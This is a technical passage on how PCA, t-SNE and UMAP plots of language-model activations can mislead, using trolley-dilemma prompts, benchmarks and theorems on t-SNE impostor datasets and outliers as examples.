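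With ordinary prompts, the two groups matched the sentiment of the reviews well. The researchers then added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and the first component now mostly distinguished Banana from Shed. In a plot of the first three components, the prompts grouped most clearly by random word, but a weaker grouping by sentiment was still visible. The model still represented sentiment, and the first component mostly reflected the random word because that word accounted for more of the variance.

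A more realistic version gave similar results. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, which was randomly positive or negative. PCA grouped the reviews by Alice's opinion, with subgroups for the actual sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

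A random word can affect the result of the subtraction even though it is the same in both versions of a review. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that a feature the two versions share can cause a difference between them, for example if "Banana" changes how the model represents the contrast between "positive" and "negative". Matching prompts in pairs therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the first component will be the feature of interest.

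Trolley dilemmas have several features of this kind, including the language and the order of the groups. The type of preference may matter even more, because dilemmas about humans and animals use different words from dilemmas about age or fitness. There are six types, and the differences between their average activations can fill the first five components. The choice might then appear only in the sixth component or later, even if it's well above any noise threshold.

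### Unequal groups

The variance that a distinction produces depends on how many points fall on each side. If a fraction $p$ of the points belongs to one group and the averages of the two groups are a distance $D$ apart, the distinction adds a variance of

$$p(1-p)D^2$$

An even split gives $D^2/4$. With a split of 95 to 5, the same distance gives less than a fifth of that.

The mix of prompts can reverse the order of the components. Suppose half the prompts are in English and half in Chinese, and the average activations of the two languages are 6 apart. The averages of refusals and answers are 10 apart, but only 5% of the prompts are refusals. The difference between languages adds a variance of 9, and the difference between refusals and answers adds 4.75. Language therefore comes first in the plot, even though refusals differ more from answers than English does from Chinese. If the researcher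 added enough dilemmas that the model refuses, the order would switch.

Lopsided choices are common in trolley dilemmas, since many models nearly always save humans over animals. In the synthetic example, the two averages must be about 3.6 apart to reach the threshold if the choices are evenly split, and about 6 apart if the model picks one side in 90% of cases.

### Averaging before PCA

Some researchers average activations within groups before running PCA. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had models play a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for up to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The researchers recorded activations from the open model gpt-oss-20b in 50 games at each of two levels of reasoning effort. They then averaged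 the activations across games for each combination of round, chosen button and effort level. The first four principal components explained more than 60% of the variance in these averages.

That percentage describes the averages, not the individual activations. Averaging over $k$ games divides the variance of independent noise by $k$ but preserves the differences between the groups, so explained variance goes up. Plotting only the averages also hides the spread within each group, so a reader can't judge whether the groups overlap.

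In the synthetic example, averaging the 100 points in each combination of language and choice leaves four points. PCA on these gives components with 82.5%, 9.8% and 7.7% of the variance. The second component separates the choices cleanly, but the third is pure noise and explains nearly as much variance. In the full space, the orange and blue averages for English are about 9.7 apart. If we had coloured the English points by flipping coins, the two averages would still be about 9.1 apart, because the averages of any two groups of 100 noisy points differ a little in each of the 4,096 coordinates. A plot of the averages alone would therefore look much the same whether the colours showed real choices or coin flips.

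Averaging is safer when the groups have nothing to do with the colour. Suppose the model makes the same choice in English and Chinese. Averaging the two versions of each dilemma leaves 200 points with half the noise variance and removes the difference between the languages. The choice signal, measured in units of the noise variance, rises from 2.89 to 5.8. The threshold rises only to 4.5, so PCA can now find the choice. This assumes that the noise in the two versions is independent, which is too optimistic for translations of the same text.

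Guiomar and colleagues trained linear probes on individual activations to predict the chosen button, and the probes explained more than 80% of the variance in choices in games not used to train them. The researchers also measured distances to the average activation for each button in all 2,880 dimensions. They used the PCA plot only to illustrate a single game. The activations in that game moved from the region for button C to the region for button A after the evidence switched when reasoning effort was high, but stayed near C when it was low.

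### Waves and arches

When points have a natural order, such as the rounds of a game or the tokens of a text, PCA can produce smooth curves that reflect only that order. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) discusses several earlier studies in which data without oscillation had wave-shaped components. Noise, gradual change over time or space, and small shifts between recordings can each cause this. Typically each component has its own frequency, and the slowest wave explains the most variance.

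A random walk is a simple example. Suppose each token's activation equals the previous one plus a random step in many dimensions. For a long text of $T$ tokens, the score of token $t$ on the first component is close to a multiple of $\cos(\pi t/T)$, and on the second close to a multiple of $\cos(2\pi t/T)$. The two components explain about 61% and 15% of the variance. Since

$$\cos(2\theta)=2\cos^2(\theta)-1$$

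the dots lie along a parabola. A reader might see a process that sets off in one direction, turns around and comes back. In fact every step was random. A curved path through a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind, unless it differs clearly from what a random walk would produce.

Some smooth curves in PCA plots reflect real structure. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and found that the vectors for the numbers of protons and neutrons formed a spiral in the first three components. To check whether the network depended on the leading components, they set the later ones to zero and ran the rest of the network on the result. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. The plots also separated even from odd numbers, which smooth waves alone would not explain. Both checks would work for language models,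 though keeping the first few components of an activation could preserve the model's answer without showing which of them matters.

### Searching for the best picture

Choosing among components as well as layers makes it more likely that a plot will separate the colours by chance. Ten components from each of 32 layers give a researcher 320 axes and 1,440 same-layer pairs of axes to choose from. With 40 dilemmas and colours assigned by coin flip, the best of 320 unrelated axes would have a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the colours, which puts the average orange and blue dots about one standard deviation apart. With 400 dilemmas, the best correlation would be only about 0.15. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of axes is smaller and the risk is somewhat lower, but plots of few dilemmas can still easily look convincing by chance. A researcher can check for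 this by shuffling the colours, repeating the whole search and seeing how well the best plot separates them.

### How well components match concepts

Several benchmarks have measured how well PCA finds concepts in activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each. For every concept they had 72 texts that contained it and 72 that didn't. They took the first principal component of the activations from the texts with the concept, then used the scores along it to detect the concept in new texts. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking:

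| Method | Uses labels to find the direction or weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two averages | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Counting words | Yes | 0.914 |
| First principal component | No | 0.652 |

In the larger model, PCA scored only 0.559 at one of the two layers. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they included the texts without the concept, which they had left out of the PCA. They consider it impressive that PCA beats guessing without labels. Still, on the same texts, the direction between the two averages was an almost perfect detector, so the activations contained the information, but the first component mostly captured something else. The score for counting words also shows that many of these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. A moral choice between two groups in a fixed template is probably harder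 to detect.

PCA might do better if we could pick the right components instead of using only the first. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tested this on facts in Llama 2 7B. The model represents Paris as being in France, in Europe and French-speaking, and the researchers tried to change one of these without changing the others. They computed all the components and trained a classifier to pick those that predicted, say, the continent. They then replaced the values of those components with the values from a prompt about Tokyo. If the method works, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

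On cities and other entities that the method had not seen, PCA scored 39.5%, slightly worse than replacing the whole activation (40.5%). The best method, which learned its directions from labelled interventions, scored 60.1%. PCA did poorly because its components didn't line up with the separate facts. It had not lost any information, since the full set of components is only a rotation of the original space.

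Principal components must be at right angles to each other, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the underlying features often correlate or partly overlap. If the directions for the choice and the language were 60 degrees apart, and the first component lay along the language direction, no later component could lie along the choice direction. The survey adds that variance over the whole dataset doesn't capture much of the interesting information, which depends on context or appears only in certain regions of the space.

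In some settings of the benchmark *MIB* (2025), PCA beats sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into a few active features out of thousands, according to the same survey. *MIB* also uses labels to select components, and judges them by whether swapping them changes the model's output in the expected way. PCA still generally trails simple methods that use labels. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports a newer method that needs no labels and outscored both PCA and sparse autoencoders by 3 to 16 points on the benchmark's version of the task about cities.

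### When the first component does match

The most variable direction is sometimes the one the researcher is looking for. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared questions that require reasoning, such as maths problems, with questions that require recall, such as the capital of a country. They took last-token activations from four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question. The first principal component captured most of that difference. In the PCA plots of a middle layer, a straight line separated the two kinds of question fairly well.

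The researchers also had evidence beyond the plots. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in one benchmark needed, and in Llama 3 8B these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the position of each question's activations along the direction between the averages. Coding problems, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary. When the researchers pushed activations towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the recall side for recall questions, the models answered both kinds better.

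This result is consistent with the failures above. Maths problems and questions about capitals differ in vocabulary, format and the kind of answer they need, so the distance between their averages can easily exceed every other source of variance. Hong and colleagues argue that wording alone doesn't explain the separation, because the same direction worked across subjects, question formats and languages. But they needed labels to calculate the difference between the averages and check that the first component matched it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* also found that the first component often tracks whether a statement is true, after its method removed the largest irrelevant difference by centring and subtracting matched pairs.

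Orange and blue trolley dilemmas come from the same template and may differ in only a few words. The average activations of the two groups are likely to be much closer together than those of maths problems and questions about capitals, so there is less reason to expect the first component to separate the dilemmas by choice.

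## Projecting the activations with t-SNE

PCA can only show differences along its leading directions. t-SNE instead tries to keep points that are neighbours in the original data close together in the plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, building on a method that Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002. One of their tests used 6,000 images of handwritten digits, each a list of 784 pixel values. The plot separated the ten digits almost perfectly, although t-SNE didn't use the labels to place the dots.

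t-SNE also finds groups in vectors from language models. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of such methods, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two principal components held only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur. The t-SNE plot had many clusters, and these matched topics such as video games or individual countries. Dilemmas may well group by topic in the same way, whatever the model chooses.

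### Affinities between activations

For each point $x_i$, t-SNE gives every other point $x_j$ an affinity between 0 and 1:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the full space. The numerator is a Gaussian centred on $x_i$ with width, or bandwidth, $\sigma_i$. Dividing by the sum makes each point's affinities add up to 1.

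Suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, and its bandwidth is 1. The bell curve has heights $e^{-1/2}=0.607$ and $e^{-2}=0.135$, which sum to 0.742. The affinities are therefore 0.607/0.742 = 0.82 and 0.135/0.742 = 0.18. The second neighbour is twice as far away as the first, but its affinity is less than a quarter as large.

### From perplexity to bandwidth

The analyst doesn't set the bandwidths directly. Instead, they choose one perplexity for the whole plot, defined as

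$$2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours a point has. With affinities of 0.82 and 0.18, the perplexity is 1.6. Raising the bandwidth to 2 makes the affinities more equal (0.59 and 0.41) and increases the perplexity to 1.97. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the nearer neighbour gets more than 99% of the affinity and the perplexity falls to 1.02.

Perplexity always rises with bandwidth, so the program can find the right bandwidth for each point by repeatedly narrowing a range. Points in crowded regions end up with small bandwidths and isolated points with large ones.

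In the synthetic example with two languages, an English point and a Chinese point were typically only 2.4% further apart than two English points. But this adds 400 to the squared distance, and affinity falls exponentially with squared distance. At a perplexity of 30, only about 1% of an English point's affinity goes to Chinese points. A difference in choice adds 11.6 to the squared distance, so points with the other choice still get about 46% of the affinity. A t-SNE plot of these data would show two language clusters with orange and blue mixed in both, much like the PCA plot.

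### Making affinities mutual

Affinities can be one-sided. Put the point from the first example, A, at position 0 on a line, with B at 1 and C at −2, and give all three a bandwidth of 1. A gives C an affinity of 0.18, but C gives A 0.92, because B is even further from C. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of points $n$:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This gives 0.30 for A and B, 0.18 for A and C, and 0.016 for B and C. These values add up to 1 when each pair is counted in both directions. The averaging also gives every point some influence on the plot. If t-SNE used one bell curve for all pairs, an outlier would have tiny affinities to every other point, and its dot could go almost anywhere.

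### The heavy tail and the crowding problem

The dots on the page have affinities too. For dots at positions $y_i$ and $y_j$,

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE replaces the bell curve with a Student t-distribution (the "t" in its name), whose heavy tail falls off much more slowly with distance.

The earlier method used a bell curve on the page as well, and its dots crowded together in the middle because a page has too little room for points at moderate distances. Doubling the radius multiplies a circle's area by four and a ten-dimensional ball's volume by 1,024. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) gives an example with ten well-separated clusters in ten dimensions, all equally far apart. A layout that kept the clusters at roughly their original distances put them on a ring with a circumference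 of about 28. Each cluster was about 7 wide, so the ring had room for only about four, and they overlapped.

The t-distribution's heavy tail lets moderately distant points move much further apart. Ignoring the sum in the denominator, the bell curve $e^{-d^2}$ has a height of 0.018 at a distance of 2 units, and the t-distribution has the same height at 7.3 units. Close neighbours hardly move, with a distance of 0.5 units becoming 0.53. The uneven stretching opens gaps between groups, so some of the white space in a t-SNE plot comes from the method.

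### Missed and false neighbours

t-SNE looks for the layout that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each pair's term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, its affinity in the full space. If two activations are close neighbours but their dots are far apart, the term is large because a large $p_{ij}$ multiplies a large logarithm. The term adds little when distant activations have neighbouring dots, since $p_{ij}$ is tiny. Such false neighbours are still penalized indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1 and a larger share for one pair leaves less for the others.

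For example, suppose a layout gets one pair's affinity wrong, and the other pairs share the remaining affinity in the right proportions. If that pair has an affinity of 0.01 in the full space but 0.0001 in the plot, the divergence is 0.036. If the two values are swapped, it is 0.0095. Missing a true neighbour therefore raises the divergence nearly four times as much as adding a false one, so t-SNE is better at keeping neighbours together than at keeping distant points apart.

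### Moving the dots

In the original version, the dots start at random positions very close together. Gradient descent then improves the layout in small steps. The gradient for one dot is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j(p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)\left(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}$$

Each dot moves against its gradient, as if springs connected the dots. Two dots attract if their affinity is higher in the full space than on the page, and repel if it is lower. A, B and C start almost on top of each other, so every $q_{ij}$ is about 1/6, or 0.17. A and B, whose affinity in the full space is 0.30, pull together, while B and C (0.016) push apart and A and C (0.18) are nearly in balance. Each step also adds part of the previous movement, which speeds up the optimization.

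Early in the run, the program multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of their 1,000 steps, and a later implementation by van der Maaten used 12 for the first 250. The stronger attraction pulls groups into tight clumps that can move past each other easily. The factor then returns to 1 and the clumps spread out.

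Much of the clustering happens in this early phase. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, ran it with a much larger factor on 10,000 handwritten digits and found that the clusters had essentially formed by the end of it, and that the second phase mostly rearranged them. Coda and colleagues warn that if the data are only weakly clustered, the early phase has to stop in time or it can create false clusters.

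Some analysts also exaggerate the attraction between points in the last steps of the optimization. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) shows this on a million images of digits, multiplying the attraction by 12 for the last 250 of 1,000 steps. The clusters contracted and became easier to tell apart, although the data were the same.

### Settings to choose and report

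**Perplexity** usually changes the picture more than any other setting. In *Joint Characterization of Multiscale Information in High Dimensional Data*, Sousa and Small (2021) raised it from 5 to 50 on a set of image data. At 5 the clusters were compact and far apart, and as perplexity rose they spread until they filled most of the middle of the plot. Varying the early exaggeration, the step size and the number of steps had no comparable effect.

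Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested perplexity values between 5 and 50, but *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (2024) found no theoretical basis for that range. *Co-Embedding* (2021) uses 15 for fewer than 500 points, 30 for up to 8,000 and 60 above that. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gives another rule of thumb, which is to set perplexity to roughly the expected cluster size. Our 400 points include 200 per language but only about 33 for each combination of language and preference type, so a perplexity of 30 is reasonable for finding groups by preference type. With only 40 dilemmas, the same value would cover about three quarters of the other points, and small groups would be hard to see.

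Low perplexity values make tight clumps of near-identical prompts more likely, and they can also pick up noise. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) tested t-SNE on simulated data containing linked circles. A perplexity of 40 best preserved neighbours in the noisy data, but 80 best preserved neighbours in the data without noise, and only 80 separated the circles. De Bodt and colleagues suggest looking at several values and reporting the range.

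**Starting layout and seed.** A random start can put the same clusters in different places on each run. The seed is the number that makes a random start repeatable. A random start can also tangle the plot. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions, the result was knotted. Starting from the first two principal components usually gives a more stable arrangement, and *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) includes this step in its protocol for more faithful plots. In our example, the two languages would then start on opposite sides.

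When t-SNE starts from random positions, it's reasonable to run it several times and keep the layout with the lowest divergence. Keeping the layout that best separates orange from blue would favour separation that arose by chance.

**Number of steps.** If the run stops too soon, the dots may still be in the tight clumps left by early exaggeration. A plot that keeps changing when the run is extended isn't finished. De Bodt and colleagues recommend the software's defaults in most cases for technical settings like the number of steps and the step size.

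Many analysts run PCA before t-SNE and keep a few dozen components, which saves time and removes some noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30. But t-SNE can't show anything that this step discards. In the synthetic example, 30 components would hold only about 14% of the variance. They would keep the differences between languages and drop most of the noise, so the languages would separate more clearly. If the choice in a real dataset lay along component 40, the t-SNE plot wouldn't show it. De Bodt and colleagues warn that the PCA step can affect the result, especially when it removes a lot of variance, so it's worth comparing plots with and without it.

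**Distance.** Most t-SNE programs use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance, by default. The main alternative is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations and so ignores their lengths. Where differences in length dominate the Euclidean distances, as they did at layer 12 in Lee's study, switching to cosine distance could rearrange the whole plot.

A full description of a t-SNE plot gives all these settings, along with the layer, token position and software version. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend equal scales on both axes and no tick marks, since the distances between clusters aren't meaningful. They suggest reporting a quality measure too, such as the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest in the plot.

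### When t-SNE is guaranteed to show clusters

t-SNE provably shows clusters in the data that are round enough and far enough apart. Linderman and Steinerberger proved the first part of this result. They assume that any two points in the same cluster have at least a tenth of the affinity they would have if it were split evenly within the cluster, and they limit the exaggeration factor and the step size. Under these conditions, each cluster's dots contract exponentially fast during early exaggeration. The less affinity a cluster's points have to other clusters, the smaller the cluster gets.

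This doesn't rule out two clusters contracting to the same spot. Arora and colleagues closed that gap under somewhat different conditions:

- **Round clusters.** Within a cluster, squared distances concentrate around a value $b$. None is below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$. A small $\gamma$ means a tight concentration.
- **Separation.** The squared distance between points in different clusters is at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger of the two clusters' values of $b$.
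- **Size and number.** No cluster is smaller than a tenth of the average size, and the number of clusters is far below $n^{1/5}$.

With suitable settings, at least 99% of random starts then lead to a plot in which every cluster is visible. A cluster is visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as either is from any dot outside the cluster. In the theorem's proof, the centres of the clusters start slightly apart by chance and barely move while the clusters shrink around them, so the arrangement of the clusters on the page comes from the random start.

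For t-SNE to separate round Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, their averages need to be about $d^{1/4}$ standard deviations apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 8 standard deviations. In the synthetic example, the languages are 20 apart and the choices 3.4, so t-SNE should separate the languages but not the choices, which agrees with the affinities worked out above.

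The ignored factors are large, though. With 400 points, the exact separation condition requires the averages of the two languages to be roughly 90 apart. The theorem also needs an exaggeration factor far above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ and far below $n$, where $k$ is the number of clusters and $n$ is the number of points. For two clusters and 400 points, the lower limit is about 480 and the upper limit is 400, so no factor qualifies. Ten clusters would need far more than 100,000 points. Experience shows that t-SNE often separates clusters in much smaller datasets, but this theorem doesn't establish that.

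*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) notes that the two proofs use different definitions of well-clustered data, but says they are similar enough that both conclusions probably hold in practice. However, *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) cites experiments in which t-SNE failed to reveal clusters in real datasets that violate the conditions of Arora and colleagues, even though the data were easy to cluster.

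A visible cluster can have the same average as the rest of the data. Arora and colleagues also proved that when two Gaussian groups share a centre and one is spread 1.5 to 10 times as widely as the other, the tighter group still shows up as a cluster. The guarantee that clusters in the data will appear in the plot doesn't hold in reverse. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with almost no clusters can produce a plot with clear ones.

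### UMAP

Several studies of moral representations use UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced. It builds a network by connecting each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, with weights that fall with distance. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If a connection has weight $a$ from one point and $b$ from the other, the combined weight is $a+b-ab$. UMAP usually starts from a layout computed from this network. Connected dots then attract each other, and each dot repels a random sample of the others. The number of neighbours works much like perplexity. Low values bring out fine detail but can also produce false structure from random noise. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly dots can pack together, and McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic. UMAP's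 attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, so its clusters tend to be more compact and look more distinct than t-SNE's on the same data.

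## What distances, gaps and cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot do not show

A wide gap between two clusters in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence that the activations behind them are far apart. Bergam and colleagues proved that every plot t-SNE can produce, even one with clear clusters, could also have come from points that are almost equally far from one another.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

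To get a point's affinities, t-SNE converts each squared distance $d^2$ into the height of a bell curve and divides it by the sum of all the heights. If we add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance, each height becomes

$$e^{-(d^2+C)/2\sigma^2}=e^{-C/2\sigma^2}\cdot e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma^2}$ is the same for all of a point's neighbours. It multiplies the numerator and every term in the sum, so it cancels and the affinities don't change. Perplexity depends only on the affinities, so the program chooses the same bandwidths as before.

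In the earlier example with a bandwidth of 1, neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4 had affinities of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives 101 and 104. The heights are now tiny, but the first is still 4.5 times the second, so the affinities are still 0.82 and 0.18. The distances themselves have gone from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, so the farther neighbour was twice as far away as the nearer one and is now only 1.015 times as far.

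Multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the affinities either, because the bandwidths scale in proportion. t-SNE uses the data only through the affinities, so a dataset and all its shifted and rescaled versions have the same best-fitting layouts.

### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Independent noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. In the synthetic example with two languages, it adds 8,192 on average, with a standard deviation across pairs of about 181, or 2.2% of the average.

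t-SNE cancels the 8,192 but not the variation around it. The 400 that a difference in language adds is more than twice the standard deviation, so the languages separate in the plot. The 11.6 from a difference in choice is far too small to notice. This is also why the required separation in the theorem of Arora and colleagues grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions. The variation grows with the square root, and a separation of $\Delta$ adds $\Delta^2$ to the squared distance.

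Bergam and colleagues used t-SNE to plot samples from two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between the points became more similar, but the plots hardly changed.

### Impostor datasets

An impostor, in the terminology of Bergam and colleagues, is a dataset with much weaker clusters than the original but the same t-SNE plot. They measured the strength of the clusters with the silhouette score. For one point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and $b$ the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

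$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette score of the dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when the clusters are hardly further apart than their own members.

Suppose that any two points in the same cluster are 1 apart and any two points in different clusters are 10 apart. Adding a constant to the squared distances has this effect:

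| Constant added | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 14.14 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 100.005 | 100.50 | 0.005 |

All three datasets have the same affinities, so they have the same t-SNE plots. By the theorem, for any dataset and any way of dividing it into clusters, there is an impostor with the same possible plots at every perplexity and a silhouette score that is as small a fraction of the original's as we like. The same holds for two other common measures of cluster strength.

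We can build an impostor by adding one new coordinate for each point, set to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C/2+C/2=C$ to their squared distance. An impostor for 400 activations needs at most 399 dimensions, so it fits in a 4,096-dimensional space.

This construction keeps all the original coordinates, so if a hyperplane separated the orange points from the blue ones before, it still does. The theorem is therefore about distances, and is not evidence against the claim that the activations encode the model's choice.

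Bergam and colleagues started with a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed a second set of points with the new distances. The clusters in the second set were far weaker, but its t-SNE plot was hard to distinguish from the plot of the real cells.

This shows only that a t-SNE plot can't rule out real activations being like the impostor. Some data, such as the synthetic example, do come close to it.

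PCA also draws clear clusters for an impostor. The constant adds the same amount of variance to every component, which stretches the axes but otherwise leaves the arrangement of the dots unchanged. But the share of variance explained by the first two components falls. For 400 points and a very large constant, it would be little more than 2/399, or 0.5%. A careful reader could notice the problem from that figure, but a t-SNE plot has no comparable one.

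If the analyst runs PCA before t-SNE, the original and impostor datasets no longer have identical affinities. But in tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

### Tiny changes and single points

If we shrink any dataset until its largest squared distance is 0.01, and then add 1 to every squared distance, the results all lie between 1 and 1.01. The distances then differ from one another by at most about 0.5%, but t-SNE can still produce the same plots as before. So two datasets with almost identical distances can produce completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues showed this by starting with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changing the squared distances by at most 1%, which produced strikingly different plots.

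They designed those changes to produce particular pictures, and random rounding errors would be very unlikely to produce the same ones. Still, the distances between points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and the plot then depends entirely on the small differences between those distances. A preparation step that looks minor, such as rescaling the coordinates, could change the plot a lot.

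Adding a single point can also destroy the clusters in a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions formed two clear clusters under t-SNE. When the researchers added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared, while the PCA plot barely changed. The effect persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

The added point distorts the plot so much because the average of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to every point than the points are to each other. If each coordinate has variance 1 and the clusters are not too far apart, the squared distance from a point to the average is about 2,000, while the squared distance to another point is about 4,000. At a perplexity of 30, more than half of each point's affinity goes to the added point. The rest is spread thinly over nearly all the other points, in both clusters.

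At a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible, all the affinity goes to the added point. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE at this setting can't distinguish certain data with a silhouette score of 0.42 from data with no clusters.

A researcher could cause this problem by accident, for example by adding the average English activation to the matrix as a landmark before running t-SNE. In the synthetic example, this average would be about 64 from each English point, while the English points are about 90 from each other. It's safer to run t-SNE on the prompts' activations alone.

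Added points can also disrupt a t-SNE plot of text data, though it took more than one to show this. The researchers used 2,225 BBC news articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology, which the language model RoBERTa had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They added 220 points, about 10%, each made by averaging random articles with the centre of a cluster that a standard algorithm had found. This halved the original articles' silhouette score by topic in the plot, even though the articles themselves had not changed.

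### Outliers

Adding 1,100 points far from the BBC articles did not weaken the topic clusters, because the t-SNE plot did not show how far away those points were.

Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the widest empty strip between it and all the other points by the largest distance among those other points. In the full space, this ratio can be a million. In a finished t-SNE plot with many points, it can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the data. In their experiments, it was seldom above 0.2, and the outlier's dot was sometimes in the middle of the others.

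The limit exists because each point's affinities to the others must add up to 1, even if all the others are far away. After t-SNE averages each pair's affinities in the two directions, an outlier still has at least half as much total affinity as a typical point. A dot far from everything in the plot would have almost none, so t-SNE moves it inwards to reduce the mismatch.

In a dataset of financial activity from 5,050 users, 50 of whom were committing fraud, PCA separated most of the fraudulent users from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. In a set of dilemmas, an outlier might be a prompt that a bug had cut off halfway, and t-SNE could easily place its dot at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

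Other researchers rate t-SNE more highly for finding outliers. Jeon and colleagues list this among the tasks that suit it, citing a user study in which people found outliers more successfully with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. De Bodt and colleagues also mention outliers among the problems such plots make visible. The disagreement may arise because some researchers mean points just outside a cluster and others mean points extremely far from everything. For activations, it's easy to avoid the question by calculating each point's distance to its nearest neighbour in the full space and looking at the largest values.

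UMAP has similar weaknesses, although the evidence comes from smaller experiments. Its plots of the blood cells and their impostor also looked alike, except that the clusters were in different places. It was just as unstable as t-SNE when all the points were nearly equally far apart, and it put outliers even deeper inside the clusters. However, it was less affected by a single added point.

### Which conclusions remain sound

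An impostor adds a constant to every squared distance, which changes the distances but not their order. If one dilemma's activation is closer to a second than to a third, it stays closer. Each point therefore keeps the same neighbours in the same order, and t-SNE mainly tries to preserve neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that t-SNE was best at preserving local structure, while PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce all the distances, were best at preserving global structure.

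Ignoring a constant shared by all the distances can also be useful. When all distances are nearly equal, two dimensions can't reproduce them meaningfully. t-SNE grouped Wikipedia paragraphs into recognisable topics, while MDS produced a blur from the same paragraphs. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring the constant may help filter out noise.

Whether t-SNE exaggerates the clusters or cleans up the data therefore depends on what the distances share. In the synthetic example, the shared part is pure noise, which obscures a real difference between the languages. In real activations, it could include information about the wording or the characters, which the model may well use. t-SNE removes the shared part in both cases, and the plot looks the same.

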